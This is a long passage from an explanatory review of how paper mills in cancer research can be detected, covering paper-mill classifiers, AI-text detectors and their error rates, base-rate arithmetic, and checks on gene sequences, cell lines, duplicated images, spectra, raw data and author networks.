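In *Analyzing the Evolution of Scientific Misconduct Based on the Language of Retracted Papers*, Bless and colleagues trained detectors on retracted papers from all years together, then estimated how many abstracts from each year between 1980 and 2024 resembled them. They tracked how common one style was and treated the style itself as fixed, so the study is not the history of mills' changing wording that its title might suggest.

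They sampled 12,000 papers a year across all fields, and 390,474 papers in the full sample had abstracts. The best classifier's yearly results rose and fell with the rate of confirmed paper-mill retractions, with a correlation of 0.79 (1 would be a perfect correlation). This is less impressive than it sounds, because two figures that both rise over four decades will correlate quite easily. Such a correlation isn't automatic, however, since the same comparison for falsified data gave −0.17.

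Bless and colleagues warn against reading their estimates as the true rate of misconduct, but they consider the trends useful. They suggest that a large publisher could use them to measure whether its anti-fraud policies work, without waiting years for retractions. This would work only if the detector's sensitivity held steady. If mills adopted LLMs in the same year that a publisher tightened its checks, the estimates would fall and the publisher would attribute the drop to its policy.

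### The nearest tests

A direct test would be to run a paper-mill classifier on abstracts that an LLM had written or paraphrased, or to train it on early papers and test it on later ones. The BMJ article reports neither test for the QUT classifier. It gives missed papers by year, but only for years that the classifier's training data also cover.

The other retraction studies also mix years across their training and test sets. Bless and colleagues divided their papers at random, so the test set contains writing styles from the same periods as the training set. They also trained a classifier for papers retracted as "randomly generated content", which reached an F1 score of 0.93. This score doesn't measure how well a detector would handle a switch to LLM text, because the classifier had learned from other papers in the same category, and the category is not limited to LLM text.

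Fletcher and Stevenson also split their papers at random, and they stopped at 2020 partly because automated writing tools became more common afterwards. They found that publication year was the most useful piece of information for their simpler models, and concluded that the models had learned how retraction patterns changed over time. But removing the year lowered the average accuracy of the eight simpler models only from about 64.5% to 64.1%, so this is only weak evidence that such models depend on the period.

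The best measurements of distribution shift come from Nakajima and Mizuno, who studied AI-text detectors rather than paper-mill classifiers. They had 23 LLM versions rewrite 4,000 abstracts that the journal *PNAS* published before ChatGPT existed. They trained detectors to tell the rewrites from the originals, setting each detector to mistakenly flag 1% of the human-written abstracts.

A detector trained on the same LLM version it was judging caught 99.9% of the rewrites in the median case. Detectors trained only on earlier versions from the same company still caught more than 85% for 18 of the 20 versions that had a predecessor. For the other two, they caught only 26.6% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a model from Meta. A detector trained on GPT-4 and never updated caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by GPT-5 or any later OpenAI version in the study.

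Differences in vocabulary explained much of the pattern. Nakajima and Mizuno compared how often each LLM version used each word, and found that detection transferred poorly between versions with very different word frequencies. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer differed most from their predecessors.

The QUT classifier would probably not fall as far as 3.8%, because it can still use subject words such as "knockdown". A detector in this experiment has to rely on style, since the original and the rewrite describe the same research. But the results show that a text detector can do well on one new model after another and then fail suddenly, so a good score on last year's papers is only weak evidence that it will work on this year's.

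### When LLMs leave a pattern of their own

LLM-written papers could also be easier to recognise than the old ones. A mill that wants hundreds of manuscripts would probably reuse one set of instructions and change the gene and the cancer, so the instructions would serve as a template. If several mills used the same model in the same way, their papers might resemble each other even if the mills had never shared a text.

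Models from the same period often prefer the same words, so a mill that switches to another company's model may not change its style much. Some of Nakajima and Mizuno's results support this. A detector trained on rewrites by a November 2024 version of GPT-4o caught 99.5% of the rewrites by Llama 3.3, another company's model.

*Detecting Fraud-Associated Characteristics in the Medical AI Literature* covers 2,478 papers about AI in medicine, published between 2018 and 2025. Those retracted for AI-generated content had twice the density of boilerplate phrases of other retracted papers. This runs against the idea that LLMs make fakes less formulaic, but journals are most likely to notice AI-generated text when it is clumsy, so the retracted papers may be the worst examples. A detector can also depend heavily on when its training papers were retracted. The most useful features in this study were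 general signs of writing quality, such as varied vocabulary, because retractions from Hindawi in 2021 and 2022 dominated the data.

In *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025), researchers searched titles and abstracts for 12 words that LLMs tend to overuse. In 2024, 15.8% of retracted papers contained at least one, compared with 8.1% of published papers. The study presents this gap as a reason for further research, not as evidence that LLM use leads to retraction. Such words are almost useless on their own for picking out fraud, because they appeared in 245,741 published papers and only 262 retracted ones.

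Mass-produced analyses of public health data already have a recognisable form. The GRADE Working Group (2026), which develops methods for rating medical evidence, advises systematic reviewers to treat formulaic titles, implausibly large effects and a lack of correction for multiple tests as warning signs. The QUT classifier is unlikely to be much help with these papers, because it was trained mainly on laboratory studies and flags under 2% of cancer epidemiology papers.

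A detector can use a new shared pattern only if it has learned it, and few of the QUT classifier's training examples could contain one. To learn it, the classifier would also need controls that include genuine cancer papers polished by LLMs. Otherwise, it could separate new LLM-written mill papers from genuine ones by recognising LLM text, and would then flag honest papers whose grammar had been fixed with a chatbot.

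### How to test it

The QUT team could measure the effect with the 276 mill papers and 275 controls from its internal test. Several current LLMs could produce two new versions of each mill abstract:

- **A paraphrase:** the LLM receives the old abstract and rewords it.
- **A fresh version:** the LLM receives only the gene, the cancer type and the claimed results, and writes an abstract without the old text.

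The classifier would then score the original and both new versions at its existing threshold. Since the claims stay the same, any change in score must come from the writing. If sensitivity fell from 87% to 60%, the classifier would miss about 75 more of the 276 papers, far too many to attribute to chance. If sensitivity fell further for the fresh versions than for the paraphrases, that would suggest the classifier relies partly on how a template arranges its claims within sentences, which a paraphrase may preserve.

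The controls also need to be rewritten with an LLM, because honest authors use LLMs too. If polishing raised their scores, specificity would fall, and the classifier would penalise people for getting help with their English. Nakajima and Mizuno's experiment involved about 92,000 rewritten abstracts, so rewriting a few thousand would be a small task by comparison.

In a second test, the team could train a new copy of the model only on mill papers published up to 2020, then test it on those from 2021 to 2024. This would show how quickly sensitivity declines as mills change their habits, whether because of AI or for other reasons.

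Outsiders cannot access the QUT classifier, but they could run similar tests on the classifiers from Bless and colleagues, who published their code, data and trained models. Mills can download those too, and could keep rewording an abstract until its score dropped. Bless and colleagues acknowledge this risk but think the benefits of openness outweigh it.

Rewritten abstracts would still only simulate what mills do. A mill might give its LLM better instructions than a researcher would, or edit the result by hand. The most convincing test set would be papers that a mill is known to have sold since 2023, with evidence of how it wrote them, but hardly any such papers have been identified.

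## Detectors of AI-written text and what they can say about fraud

If mills now write with large language models (LLMs), an editor could look for LLM text instead of old templates. AI-text detectors do this, and the best ones almost never flag papers written before ChatGPT existed. But they only estimate whether an LLM wrote the text, and an LLM can describe a real experiment as easily as an invented one. Honest cancer researchers now use LLMs so often that most papers with LLM text probably don't come from mills.

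### What the two kinds of detector learn

The QUT classifier and an AI-text detector can be built on nearly the same model. They differ in the labels on their training examples. Instead of mill papers and presumed genuine ones, the developers of an AI-text detector use LLM-written and human-written passages, and whether the content is true plays no part. The right answer for the same paper can therefore differ:

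| Paper | Right answer for a paper-mill classifier | Right answer for an AI-text detector |
|---|---|---|
| Invented study, typed from a template in 2019 | Flag | No flag |
| Invented study, written by an LLM in 2026 | Flag | Flag |
| Real study, written by its authors | No flag | No flag |
| Real study, rewritten by an LLM | No flag | Flag |

A small experiment in Richard She's January 2026 preprint, *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature*, illustrates the last row. He removed a section from each of ten real papers from 2021 and had four LLMs write replacements based on the rest of the paper. Pangram, a commercial detector, labelled every section written by three of the four models as fully AI-generated. Those labels were correct, but the research reported in the papers was still real.

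### Trained classifiers

Most current detectors are trained classifiers. To make training examples, Nakajima and Mizuno had an LLM reduce each human-written abstract to key points, then expand those points into a new abstract. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, on 3,164 originals and one rewrite of each, and set the threshold using human-written abstracts left out of training. The detector Pangram also scores overlapping passages of several hundred words, so it can identify an LLM-written paragraph in an otherwise human-written paper.

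Such classifiers do very well on text like their training examples. Glazkova and Glazkov (2022), in *Detecting Generated Scientific Papers using an Ensemble of Transformer Models*, reached an F1 score of 99.24 out of 100 and came third in a 2022 contest. Some of the machine text was easy to spot. One passage read, "Olfactors, e.g. motorbikes, are used for odor detection." Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *On the Generalization and Adaptation Ability of Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, tested classifiers on academic text by five more fluent LLMs. The classifiers they had fine-tuned on the same kind of text still scored between 0.97 and 1.00, where 1 is perfect, but two ready-made ones that they did not retrain never exceeded 0.80.

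### Scores based on predictability

A second method needs no labelled examples. The detector runs the text through a language model, which gives each word a probability based on the words before it. After "Gastric cancer is one of the most common", the model might give "cancers" a probability of 0.6 and "diagnoses" 0.02. The usual summary of these probabilities is perplexity:

perplexity = e^(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*)

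The perplexity would be 2 if every word had a probability of 0.5, and 10 if every word had a probability of 0.1. LLMs tend to choose likely words, so these detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of machine text.

Newer detectors try to correct for the fact that some topics are harder to predict than others, whoever is writing. Fast-DetectGPT compares the probability of the actual words with that of alternatives the model would have produced. Binoculars uses two language models and divides the text's perplexity by a measure of how much the models' predictions differ. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Binoculars scored between 0.68 and 0.92, well below the fine-tuned classifiers.

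Formulaic human writing is predictable too. A simple perplexity detector might well flag the template abstract about ZKT4 as machine-written, even if a person wrote it in 2019. It might also flag an honest gene study full of stock phrases.

### Counting words that became common after 2022

Word counts can estimate how much LLM text a whole literature contains, without deciding which papers contain it. Suppose a word appears in a share *h* of human-written abstracts and a share *m* of LLM-written ones. If an LLM wrote a share *s* of all abstracts, the word will appear in a share *o* of them:

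*o* = (1 − *s*) × *h* + *s* × *m*, so *s* = (*o* − *h*) / (*m* − *h*)

Researchers can estimate a word's rate in human-written abstracts (*h*) by extending the trend from before ChatGPT, and its rate in LLM-written abstracts (*m*) by having LLMs rewrite old ones. With invented figures of 1% for *h*, 21% for *m* and 4% for the observed rate (*o*), the LLM share is (4 − 1) / (21 − 1), or 15%. *Beyond Via* (Geng, Dong and Poibeau, 2026) uses a more elaborate version that combines many words and several LLMs.

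In *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, Gray (2025) used indicator words to estimate that LLMs contributed to more than 10% of all papers published in 2024. Word counts also give an estimate of at least 13.5% for that year's biomedical abstracts, rising to about 40% for some combinations of country and field.

These words are poor evidence that any single paper was written with an LLM. "Underscore" and its variants appeared in 3.6% of open-access papers in PubMed Central in 2022 and about 20% in 2024, according to *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* If human use stayed at 3.6%, nearly one in five of the 2024 papers with the word would have contained it without an LLM. Human use may have risen, because people pick up words from what they read.

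Word lists also go out of date. Geng and colleagues found that newer models have dropped "delve" and "intricate", while some favour "via" and "beyond" in titles. Anyone still counting "delve" could mistake a rise in LLM use for a fall.

### LLM text in cancer journals

The most relevant figures for cancer research come from the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR), which used Pangram to analyse submissions to ten of its journals. *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, by AACR staff members Evanko and Di Natale, reports the results for 2021 to 2024.

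| Text received in 2024 | Number analysed | Number flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 11,959 | 2,749 | 23% |
| Methods sections | 11,875 | 1,209 | 10% |
| Peer reviews | 7,211 | 348 | 4.8% |

Submissions from before ChatGPT provide a good test of false alarms. Pangram flagged 40 (0.22%) of the 18,467 abstracts received between 2021 and the third quarter of 2022. The rates for methods sections and reviews were lower. Later years have no equally good test, because nobody knows which authors wrote without help.

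In late 2023 the AACR banned reviewers from using generative AI. Flagged reviews fell from 46 to 34 in a quarter, then began to rise again. (The AACR's summary calls this a drop of more than 50%, but it is 26%.)

The tool can't distinguish between text that an LLM wrote and text that it only translated or edited. The 23% therefore includes abstracts that researchers wrote themselves and asked a chatbot to correct. Editors rejected flagged manuscripts more often before peer review, wherever the authors worked. The research may have been weaker, but editors may also have disliked the prose.

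Few authors disclose their use of AI. The AACR requires them to, but fewer than 25% did, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *How the AI Debate Has Changed in Just a Few Short Years* (2025). In the first half of 2025, Pangram flagged 36% of 7,177 manuscripts, while authors disclosed AI use in 9%, according to Nature's *AI tool detects LLM-generated text in research papers and peer reviews*. The AACR does not appear to have published figures for 2026. Disclosure is even rarer in published papers. Peking University researchers found it in 76 of more than 75,000 papers, about one in 40 of those they suspected of using AI, according to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026).

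Richard She ran the same detector, Pangram, on the main text of papers in 13 biomedical journals. It found almost no LLM text in papers from 2022 to 2024, but at least one LLM passage in 12.4% of those from 2025. He attributes the late rise to publication delays, but they can't be the whole explanation, because word counts already showed LLM influence in more than a tenth of biomedical abstracts in 2024. His sample included some very selective journals, and Pangram may miss text that authors have reworked after using an LLM.

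### New models, other fields and light editing

The commercial detectors rarely flag human writing, but they miss a lot of AI-written text. Nakajima and Mizuno sent Pangram 5,000 human-written abstracts and 400 rewrites by each of 23 LLM versions. Pangram flagged one of the human-written abstracts. It missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, the newest model in the study. GPT-5 was the easiest to catch even though it was fairly recent, so a model's age alone doesn't explain the difference. Pangram retired this version of its detector on 30 September 2026, so the exact figures may no longer apply.

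Pangram missed 45.2% of rewrites in the health sciences and 33.4% in the life sciences, compared with 26.5% in the social sciences. Most cancer research falls within the health and life sciences, so a cancer journal should expect a higher miss rate than the overall average.

A journal can't fix this just by adding detectors. When Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors together, each trained on a different LLM version, the set caught nearly every rewrite but also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 versions flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites. Retraining only on new models can make detectors miss text from older ones. Detectors trained on OpenAI's three latest versions caught at most 0.2% of the rewrites by GPT-4, and a mill may still be submitting manuscripts it wrote with GPT-4.

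The amount of rewriting matters as well. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had Gemini 3 Flash rework published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. They then ran Pangram and a rival detector, GPTZero. These are the results for 306 papers published between 2013 and 2015:

| Version of the abstract | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
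|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% |
| LLM improves the original wording | 64% | 38% |
| LLM improves the wording after receiving the full article | 80% | 45% |
| LLM writes a new abstract from the article | 97% | 84% |

The second row is the closest to the case of an author who asks for help with English, though the instructions allowed more than grammar corrections. Both detectors often flagged this kind of help. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) reports much lower figures for peer reviews that people wrote and an LLM polished. Pangram labelled 3.1% of them "AI" and GPTZero 3.4%, but these figures leave out reviews labelled "mixed". How often a detector flags somebody who only wanted better English depends a lot on which labels count as a flag.

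Disguised text is the most serious problem for catching fraud. When Karr and colleagues ran the rewrites through software sold for evading detectors, the share that Pangram and GPTZero caught fell almost to zero. The benchmark results that She cites had suggested that Pangram could withstand such software. Karr and colleagues did not check whether the disguised abstracts still made scientific sense, so the evasion may introduce errors that a careful reader would notice. Even so, a mill has more reason to disguise its text than a researcher who wanted help with grammar, so detectors may mainly catch such researchers.

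### Authors writing in a second language

In the best-known evidence of bias, from 2023, detectors of the time labelled more than half of a set of English essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) attributes this to perplexity, because writers with a smaller vocabulary choose more predictable words. The detectors flagged fewer essays by non-native speakers after ChatGPT made the essays' vocabulary more varied.

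The same pattern might not hold for scientists. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 freely available detectors on manuscripts by second-language authors, along with the versions that native-speaking editors had corrected. These are some of the results for manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, which the study treats as written without LLMs:

| Detector | Original manuscripts flagged | Edited manuscripts flagged |
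|---|---|---|
| Log-rank (how high each word ranks among the model's predictions) | 100% | 100% |
| RoBERTa classifier from 2019 | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE (trained classifier) | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

All of these flags are false alarms, so a journal should not use the first two detectors in this form. But the results don't show that second-language English is the cause. Editing by a native speaker hardly changed the worst rates and raised Fast-DetectGPT's, which suggests that some detectors react to academic writing in general. The study includes no papers that native speakers wrote themselves, and the team did not test Pangram or GPTZero. One of its authors works for Wordvice, the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.

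The AACR's data are more reassuring about Pangram. In 2024, authors in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as others to submit text that it flagged. If Pangram were reacting only to second-language English, it should also have flagged many abstracts from other countries before ChatGPT, but it flagged only 40 of the 18,467 abstracts from that period. Even if all 40 came from authors outside English-speaking countries, and those authors sent half of the abstracts, their false-alarm rate would be only 0.4%. Most of the later difference therefore probably reflects real use of LLMs.

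Even an accurate detector of LLM text doesn't protect honest authors from a false suspicion of fraud. In Richard She's 2025 sample, 26% of papers from Chinese institutions contained LLM passages, compared with 7.4% from American ones. An editor who treated LLM text as a sign of a paper mill would therefore suspect honest researchers at Chinese institutions more often than those at American ones, even if the detector never made a mistake. This unfairness would come from the editor's inference, whereas the dispute over the QUT classifier is about whether the classifier itself mistakes Chinese English for mill text.

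### How much LLM text says about fraud

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 submissions to a cancer journal, 100 come from mills and 80 of those contain LLM text. The 100 and the 80 are assumptions, because nobody has measured either number. If the AACR's 23% holds for the 900 honest papers, 207 of them also contain LLM text. A perfect detector of LLM text would then flag 287 papers, and 28% of them would come from mills. At the same prevalence, about 71% of the papers flagged by the QUT classifier would come from mills, if its specificity is 96%.

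The 23% covers all AACR submissions, including any from mills. Allowing for that would lower the detection rate among honest papers to about 17% and raise the share of detected papers that come from mills to 35%, so most detected papers would still be honest.

The result depends heavily on how common LLM use is among honest authors:

| Honest papers with LLM text | Detected papers that come from mills |
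|---|---|
| 10% | 47% |
| 23% | 28% |
| 36% | 20% |
| 60% | 13% |
| 80% | 10% |

The 36% row uses the AACR's figure for the first half of 2025. In the last row, honest authors use LLMs as often as mills do, so a detection leaves the chance of fraud at its starting value of 10%. As LLM use becomes normal, a detection becomes weaker evidence of fraud, even if detectors improve.

The top row uses the AACR's figure for methods sections. If mills also used LLMs for 80% of their methods sections, which nobody has tested, LLM text there would be considerably stronger evidence of a paper mill than LLM text in an abstract, because fewer honest authors use LLMs for methods sections.

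The table also assumes that mills don't disguise their text. If a detector flagged LLM text in only 15% of mill papers but 23% of honest ones, 7% of the flagged papers would come from mills. A flag would then slightly lower the probability that a paper came from a mill.

One comparison suggests that the assumed 80% may be too high. In the 2024 word counts described earlier, retracted papers were about twice as likely as published ones to contain a word typical of LLMs, while the assumptions above imply a ratio of 3.5 (80% to 23%). With a ratio of 2 and a prevalence of 10%, about 18% of the papers a detector flags would come from mills. This is only a rough check, because not all the retractions were for paper-mill work and a list of 12 words misses a lot of LLM text.

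### False declarations

LLM text could be stronger evidence that a paper came from a mill when its authors have stated that they used no AI. At present the statement adds little, because so many honest authors don't disclose using AI. In the example of 1,000 papers, suppose a quarter of the 207 honest LLM users disclose it and none of the mills do. That leaves 155 honest papers and 80 mill papers with undisclosed LLM text, so 34% of them come from mills, up from 28%.

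Undisclosed AI text would be a much stronger sign of a paper mill if honest authors had no reason to hide their use of AI. According to *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI* (Jackson, Williams and colleagues, 2026), *The Journal of Clinical Investigation* and its sister journal now require an explicit AI statement in every published paper and say that authors should face no penalty for using AI. If such a policy led 90% of honest users to disclose, only about 21 honest papers in the example would have undisclosed LLM text. The 80 mill papers would then make up 79% of the undisclosed cases.

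But a mill can also declare its LLM use on the form, and under a policy without penalties it loses nothing by doing so. If half of the mill papers with LLM text declared it, the 79% would fall to 66%, and the 40 mill papers that declared it would no longer stand out. If all of them declared it, undeclared LLM text would no longer help identify mill papers.

An editor can still act on a false declaration without deciding whether the study is fake, because it is a specific reason to ask the authors for earlier drafts and an account of how they wrote the paper. Karr and colleagues recommend requesting both before anyone treats a detector score as evidence of misconduct. Whether a declaration is false can depend on how the journal worded its question. Many journals exempt minor copy editing from disclosure, so an author who used a chatbot only to correct grammar may have truthfully answered "no"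 and still be flagged.

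## Checks that do not depend on wording

An LLM can rewrite every sentence of an invented study, but the study still needs gene sequences, images, authors and references. Any of these can reveal the fraud, usually because the forger was careless or used the same material twice. Generative AI makes both mistakes easier to avoid. It helps the forger much less when an editor compares the paper with records kept by others, such as a hospital's list of approved studies or an author's earlier publications.

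### Gene sequences

The wrong controls in the TPD52L2 papers led Byrne, Labbé and their colleagues to build Seek & Blastn, a program that checks whether the gene sequences in a paper match their descriptions. It works in three steps:

1. It finds each sequence in the text, along with the words that describe what the sequence is for.
2. It submits the sequence to Blastn, a free search program that finds matching genes.
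3. It flags the paper if the match contradicts the description, for instance if a control that should match no human gene matches TPD52L2.

A person then checks every flagged paper by hand. For *Identification of human gene research articles with wrongly identified nucleotide sequences*, the team screened more than 11,700 papers in five groups:

| Group | Papers screened | Papers with a confirmed wrong sequence | Share |
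|---|---|---|---|
| Knockdown studies of 17 genes | 174 | 75 | 43% |
| Studies of one microRNA, miR-145 | 163 | 31 | 19% |
| Studies of the cancer drugs cisplatin and gemcitabine | 258 | 51 | 20% |
| The journal *Gene*, 2007–2018 | 7,399 | 128 | 1.7% |
| The journal *Oncology Reports*, 2014–2018 | 3,778 | 436 | 11.5% |

Some papers were in more than one group, so the total is 712. The rates don't apply to cancer research in general. The team built the first three groups around known suspect papers, and chose the two journals because they had already published papers with wrong sequences.

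The automatic step is not accurate enough to use alone. It flagged 3,423 papers, and the manual check confirmed an error in only about one in five. For the two journals, the team had to verify more than 10,000 sequences by hand. They checked only flagged papers, so the program may also have missed some errors.

A wrong sequence isn't proof of fraud, but some errors are harder to excuse. Most of the 1,535 wrong sequences were primers, the short sequences that PCR uses in pairs to copy the DNA between them. Both primers in a pair have to match the same gene. In 192 papers, both matched the same wrong gene, which could happen if somebody mixed up two labels. In 237 papers, one primer matched the claimed gene and the other matched a different one, so the experiment should not have worked as described. About a fifth of the wrong primers matched the equivalent gene in another species, typically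 a rat or mouse, which is an easy mistake for a laboratory that also works with animals.

Repeated errors can connect papers that have no authors in common. In the knockdown group, 67 of the 115 wrong sequences appeared in at least two papers. In *Oncology Reports*, about 85% of the wrong sequences appeared only once, so searching for shared errors would have missed most of them.

If the papers were forged, the forgers could have avoided these mistakes with very little work. The main genes in the 712 papers were fairly well known, with a median of 167 papers each in PubMed, compared with 31 for a randomly chosen gene. Correct sequences for such genes are in public databases and in genuine papers. How well known these genes were also complicates the idea that mills prefer neglected genes.

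An LLM that writes a sequence from memory may produce one that matches nothing, which Seek & Blastn would catch. But an LLM with access to a database can look up the right sequence, check it with Blastn and correct it before the mill submits the paper. Seek & Blastn will probably catch a smaller share of new fakes, though it remains useful for old papers, which nobody can change without notice. Unless the journal requires the sequences, a forger can also omit them, as happened in at least one of the knockdown papers.

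### Cell lines

Cancer researchers do many of their experiments on cell lines, populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory and usually come from one patient's tumour. An editor can look up a line's name in a public register and ask for its DNA profile, a short list of numbers used to identify the line.

Some cell lines are misidentified. Scancar and colleagues mention two, BGC-823 and BEL-7402, which laboratories have used as stomach and liver cancer cells. DNA tests showed that both are HeLa, a line from a cervical tumour. Laboratories buy or borrow such lines in good faith, so using one is a scientific error but only weak evidence of a paper mill.

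The cell lines on Oste and colleagues' list are more suspicious than mislabelled lines, which a laboratory can at least grow. Nobody can verify what the listed lines are, and if one never existed, no laboratory can have grown it. A listed name could still be a misspelling of a real line, so an editor should ask where the cells came from before drawing any conclusion. A genuine laboratory should be able to name the supplier or colleague who provided them, and that person or company can confirm this.

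A forger can pass the name check by choosing a common cell line from the register. An LLM can also copy the line's published DNA profile into a convincing test report, even if no cells were tested. To catch this, the journal would have to get the report directly from the testing laboratory.

### Duplicated images

Many cancer papers include western blots, pictures of dark bands that show how much of a protein each sample contains. Faking a blot used to require editing or reusing an old one, and reuse leaves evidence.

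Retraction Watch's *‘Electrophoresis porn’* (November 2026) reported that the *Journal of Cellular Biochemistry* had retracted a 2019 study of erectile dysfunction in diabetic rats. Images from the study appear in 23 unrelated papers. The sleuth René Aquarius had compared the blots on PubPeer. One laboratory can paste the wrong picture into two of its own papers by accident, but an accident is unlikely to explain the same blots in papers by many separate groups.

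No reader of a single paper could have noticed this. Finding it requires a person with a good memory for images, or software that compares each new image with an archive. The software has to recognise cropped, rotated or lightened copies as well as identical ones.

The number of comparisons also grows quickly. An archive of *n* images contains *n*(*n* − 1) / 2 pairs, which is about 500 billion for a million images. Even if the software wrongly matched only one pair in a billion, it would produce 500 false matches that someone would have to check. False matches are more likely with blots because genuine ones often look alike.

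A shared image links two papers even if a mill has rewritten every word of both, so genuine matches can reveal a whole batch of papers. As part of a study of organised fraud, Richardson, Byrne and colleagues (2025) mapped networks of papers that share images. NISO's *Study Reveals Growth of Large-Scale Fraudulent Article Submissions* (2025) summarises their findings as evidence of coordinated efforts to publish fraudulent work.

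Image generators threaten this check more than any other. A mill that makes a new blot for each paper leaves no duplicate to find. Software can instead look for signs that an image was generated, but it would probably struggle with new generators, as AI-text detectors do with new LLMs. A journal could also ask for the uncropped image in the format the camera saved, which is harder to fake than the small picture in the article, though a determined forger could fake it too.

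### AI-made spectra and raw data

*How AI will end science fraud* (Schneider, November 2026), a blog post about allegations concerning a materials researcher's papers, describes the same contest in chemistry. Schneider credits a pseudonymous sleuth, Dayo Maor, with showing how much LLMs will change. He writes that people who fake spectra used to spend hours stitching pieces together in graphics software, and that AI can now generate perfect-looking data, even raw data. AI can also find tiny duplications inside a spectrum that looks harmless.

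A spectrum shows how strongly a sample absorbs or gives off radiation at each wavelength. The peaks identify the substance, so two honest spectra of the same substance should have the same peaks. They should not have the same noise, the small random wobble between the peaks. A program can subtract the smooth curve from each spectrum and compare what remains. If the noise values, measured from their average, are *a*₁ to *a*ₙ in one spectrum and *b*₁ to *b*ₙ in the other, their correlation is

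*r* = (*a*₁*b*₁ + … + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ) / √((*a*₁² + … + *a*ₙ²)(*b*₁² + … + *b*ₙ²))

For unrelated random noise, the correlation *r* usually falls between −2/√*n* and 2/√*n*, where *n* is the number of points. With 400 points, that is between −0.1 and 0.1. A value of 0.95 would mean that the two spectra almost certainly share a source, even if nobody could see the resemblance. An instrument with a faulty sensor can put the same bump in every spectrum, so the investigator also needs other spectra from that instrument to rule this out.

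This check catches only copying. A forger who adds fresh random noise to each spectrum will pass, and adding it takes a few lines of code and no AI. LLMs mainly remove the need to know how to write that code.

Another check is whether a paper's numbers contradict each other. If a paper reports an average of 3.47 tumours per mouse in ten mice, the total would be 34.7 tumours, which is impossible, so the average or the number of mice must be wrong. A person can easily do this sum but won't do it for every number in a long paper. An LLM can check them all, and can also check whether the number of patients in the text agrees with the tables.

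Publishers are already looking at tools of this kind. A *Science* article of September 2026 by Jeffrey Brainard, listed by the University of Kentucky (2026), describes AI reviewing tools that check citations and calculations, and others that judge whether a paper's claims hold up. Checking citations and calculations is the safer use, because an editor can confirm the results quickly, while a verdict on a paper's claims is much harder to confirm.

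One chemistry case can't show how often AI finds real problems or raises false alarms. A proper test would plant known errors in some sound papers, leave others unchanged, and measure sensitivity and specificity separately. It should also include fake papers whose numbers are consistent, because an LLM can invent a dataset and compute the averages correctly from it. An AI tool that is good at finding typing mistakes could still miss such a study. Honest authors also make arithmetic errors, so finding one doesn't show that a study was invented.

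Forgers can use the same tools. A mill could run an error-finding program on its manuscript, fix whatever the program found, and run it again until it found no more errors. Sleuths therefore have a lasting advantage with papers published before such tools existed. For new submissions, a journal would need information that the mill can't test in advance.

### Requests for raw data

An editor who doubts a paper can ask for the data behind it. In the *PLOS Medicine* editorial *Open science and transparency are our strongest tools*, Lumbard and Routledge (2025) call data transparency "a frontline defense against misconduct". The request works best against forgers who have no data to send. It also gives later readers a chance to look for problems the editor missed.

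A data request is harder to satisfy with invented data if the journal requires more than a spreadsheet. For the invented ZKT4 study, a spreadsheet might contain 120 expression measurements, two for each of the 60 patients, which an LLM could generate in seconds. A fuller request would include the instrument's own files, the uncropped blots, the microscope images and each patient's survival date. The cell counts in the images would have to match the bars in the graph, and the dates in the files would have to fit the order of the experiments.

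AI can probably produce most of these files one at a time. Making them all agree is more work, and every extra file adds another chance of a contradiction that a journal could catch. This advantage for journals will shrink as AI gets better at long tasks, so a journal should not treat a complete set of files as proof that the experiment took place.

People outside the author team can offer better evidence. An editor can telephone the hospital's ethics committee to check that it approved the study, which would expose an approval letter forged by an LLM. The supplier can confirm that the laboratory bought the reagents. For an important paper, another laboratory could test a stored tissue sample.

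None of these checks helps detect mass-produced analyses of public databases, because the data are real and an editor who reran the analysis would get the published result.

Editors also don't have time to inspect the raw files for every submission. GIJN reports that the publisher Taylor & Francis had almost 4,000 ethics cases in 2023, half of them about paper mills. In 2019 it had 175, none of them about mills. Most journals would therefore have to save the fuller request for papers that another check had already flagged.

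### Author networks and provenance

Leslie McIntosh, an informatician at the research technology company Digital Science, wants investigators to pay more attention to the people behind a paper, an approach she calls forensic scientometrics. *Authorship-for-Sale* (Dominy, 2026) explains the approach through her comparison with art, where a painting is easier to forge than its provenance, the records that trace it back to the artist.

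These checks use mostly public information about the authors, including where they work, who funds them, and what they have published before and with whom. Co-authors on an honest team usually have related expertise, but a mill that sells authorship to whoever pays may put an oncologist and an oceanographer on an astronomy paper. Authors may also change their stated affiliation to avoid scrutiny by their institution, and some have given private addresses or hotels.

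No single oddity means much, because a genuine project can bring together people from distant fields, and researchers change jobs. According to Dominy, an editor should look more closely when several signs occur together. But the signs need to be independent. A young doctor with no earlier papers will also have no earlier co-authors and no grants, so counting these as three warnings would be unfair.

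McIntosh was the senior author of a preprint that traced one suspected mill, which used the name Pharmakon Neuroscience Research Network. The preprint linked the network to 120 papers in 56 journals and 312 researchers over ten years. A later analysis, covered by Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026), looked at nearly 2,000 papers with at least one co-author who listed the network as an affiliation. It found that patents, clinical guidelines and policy documents often cite these papers.

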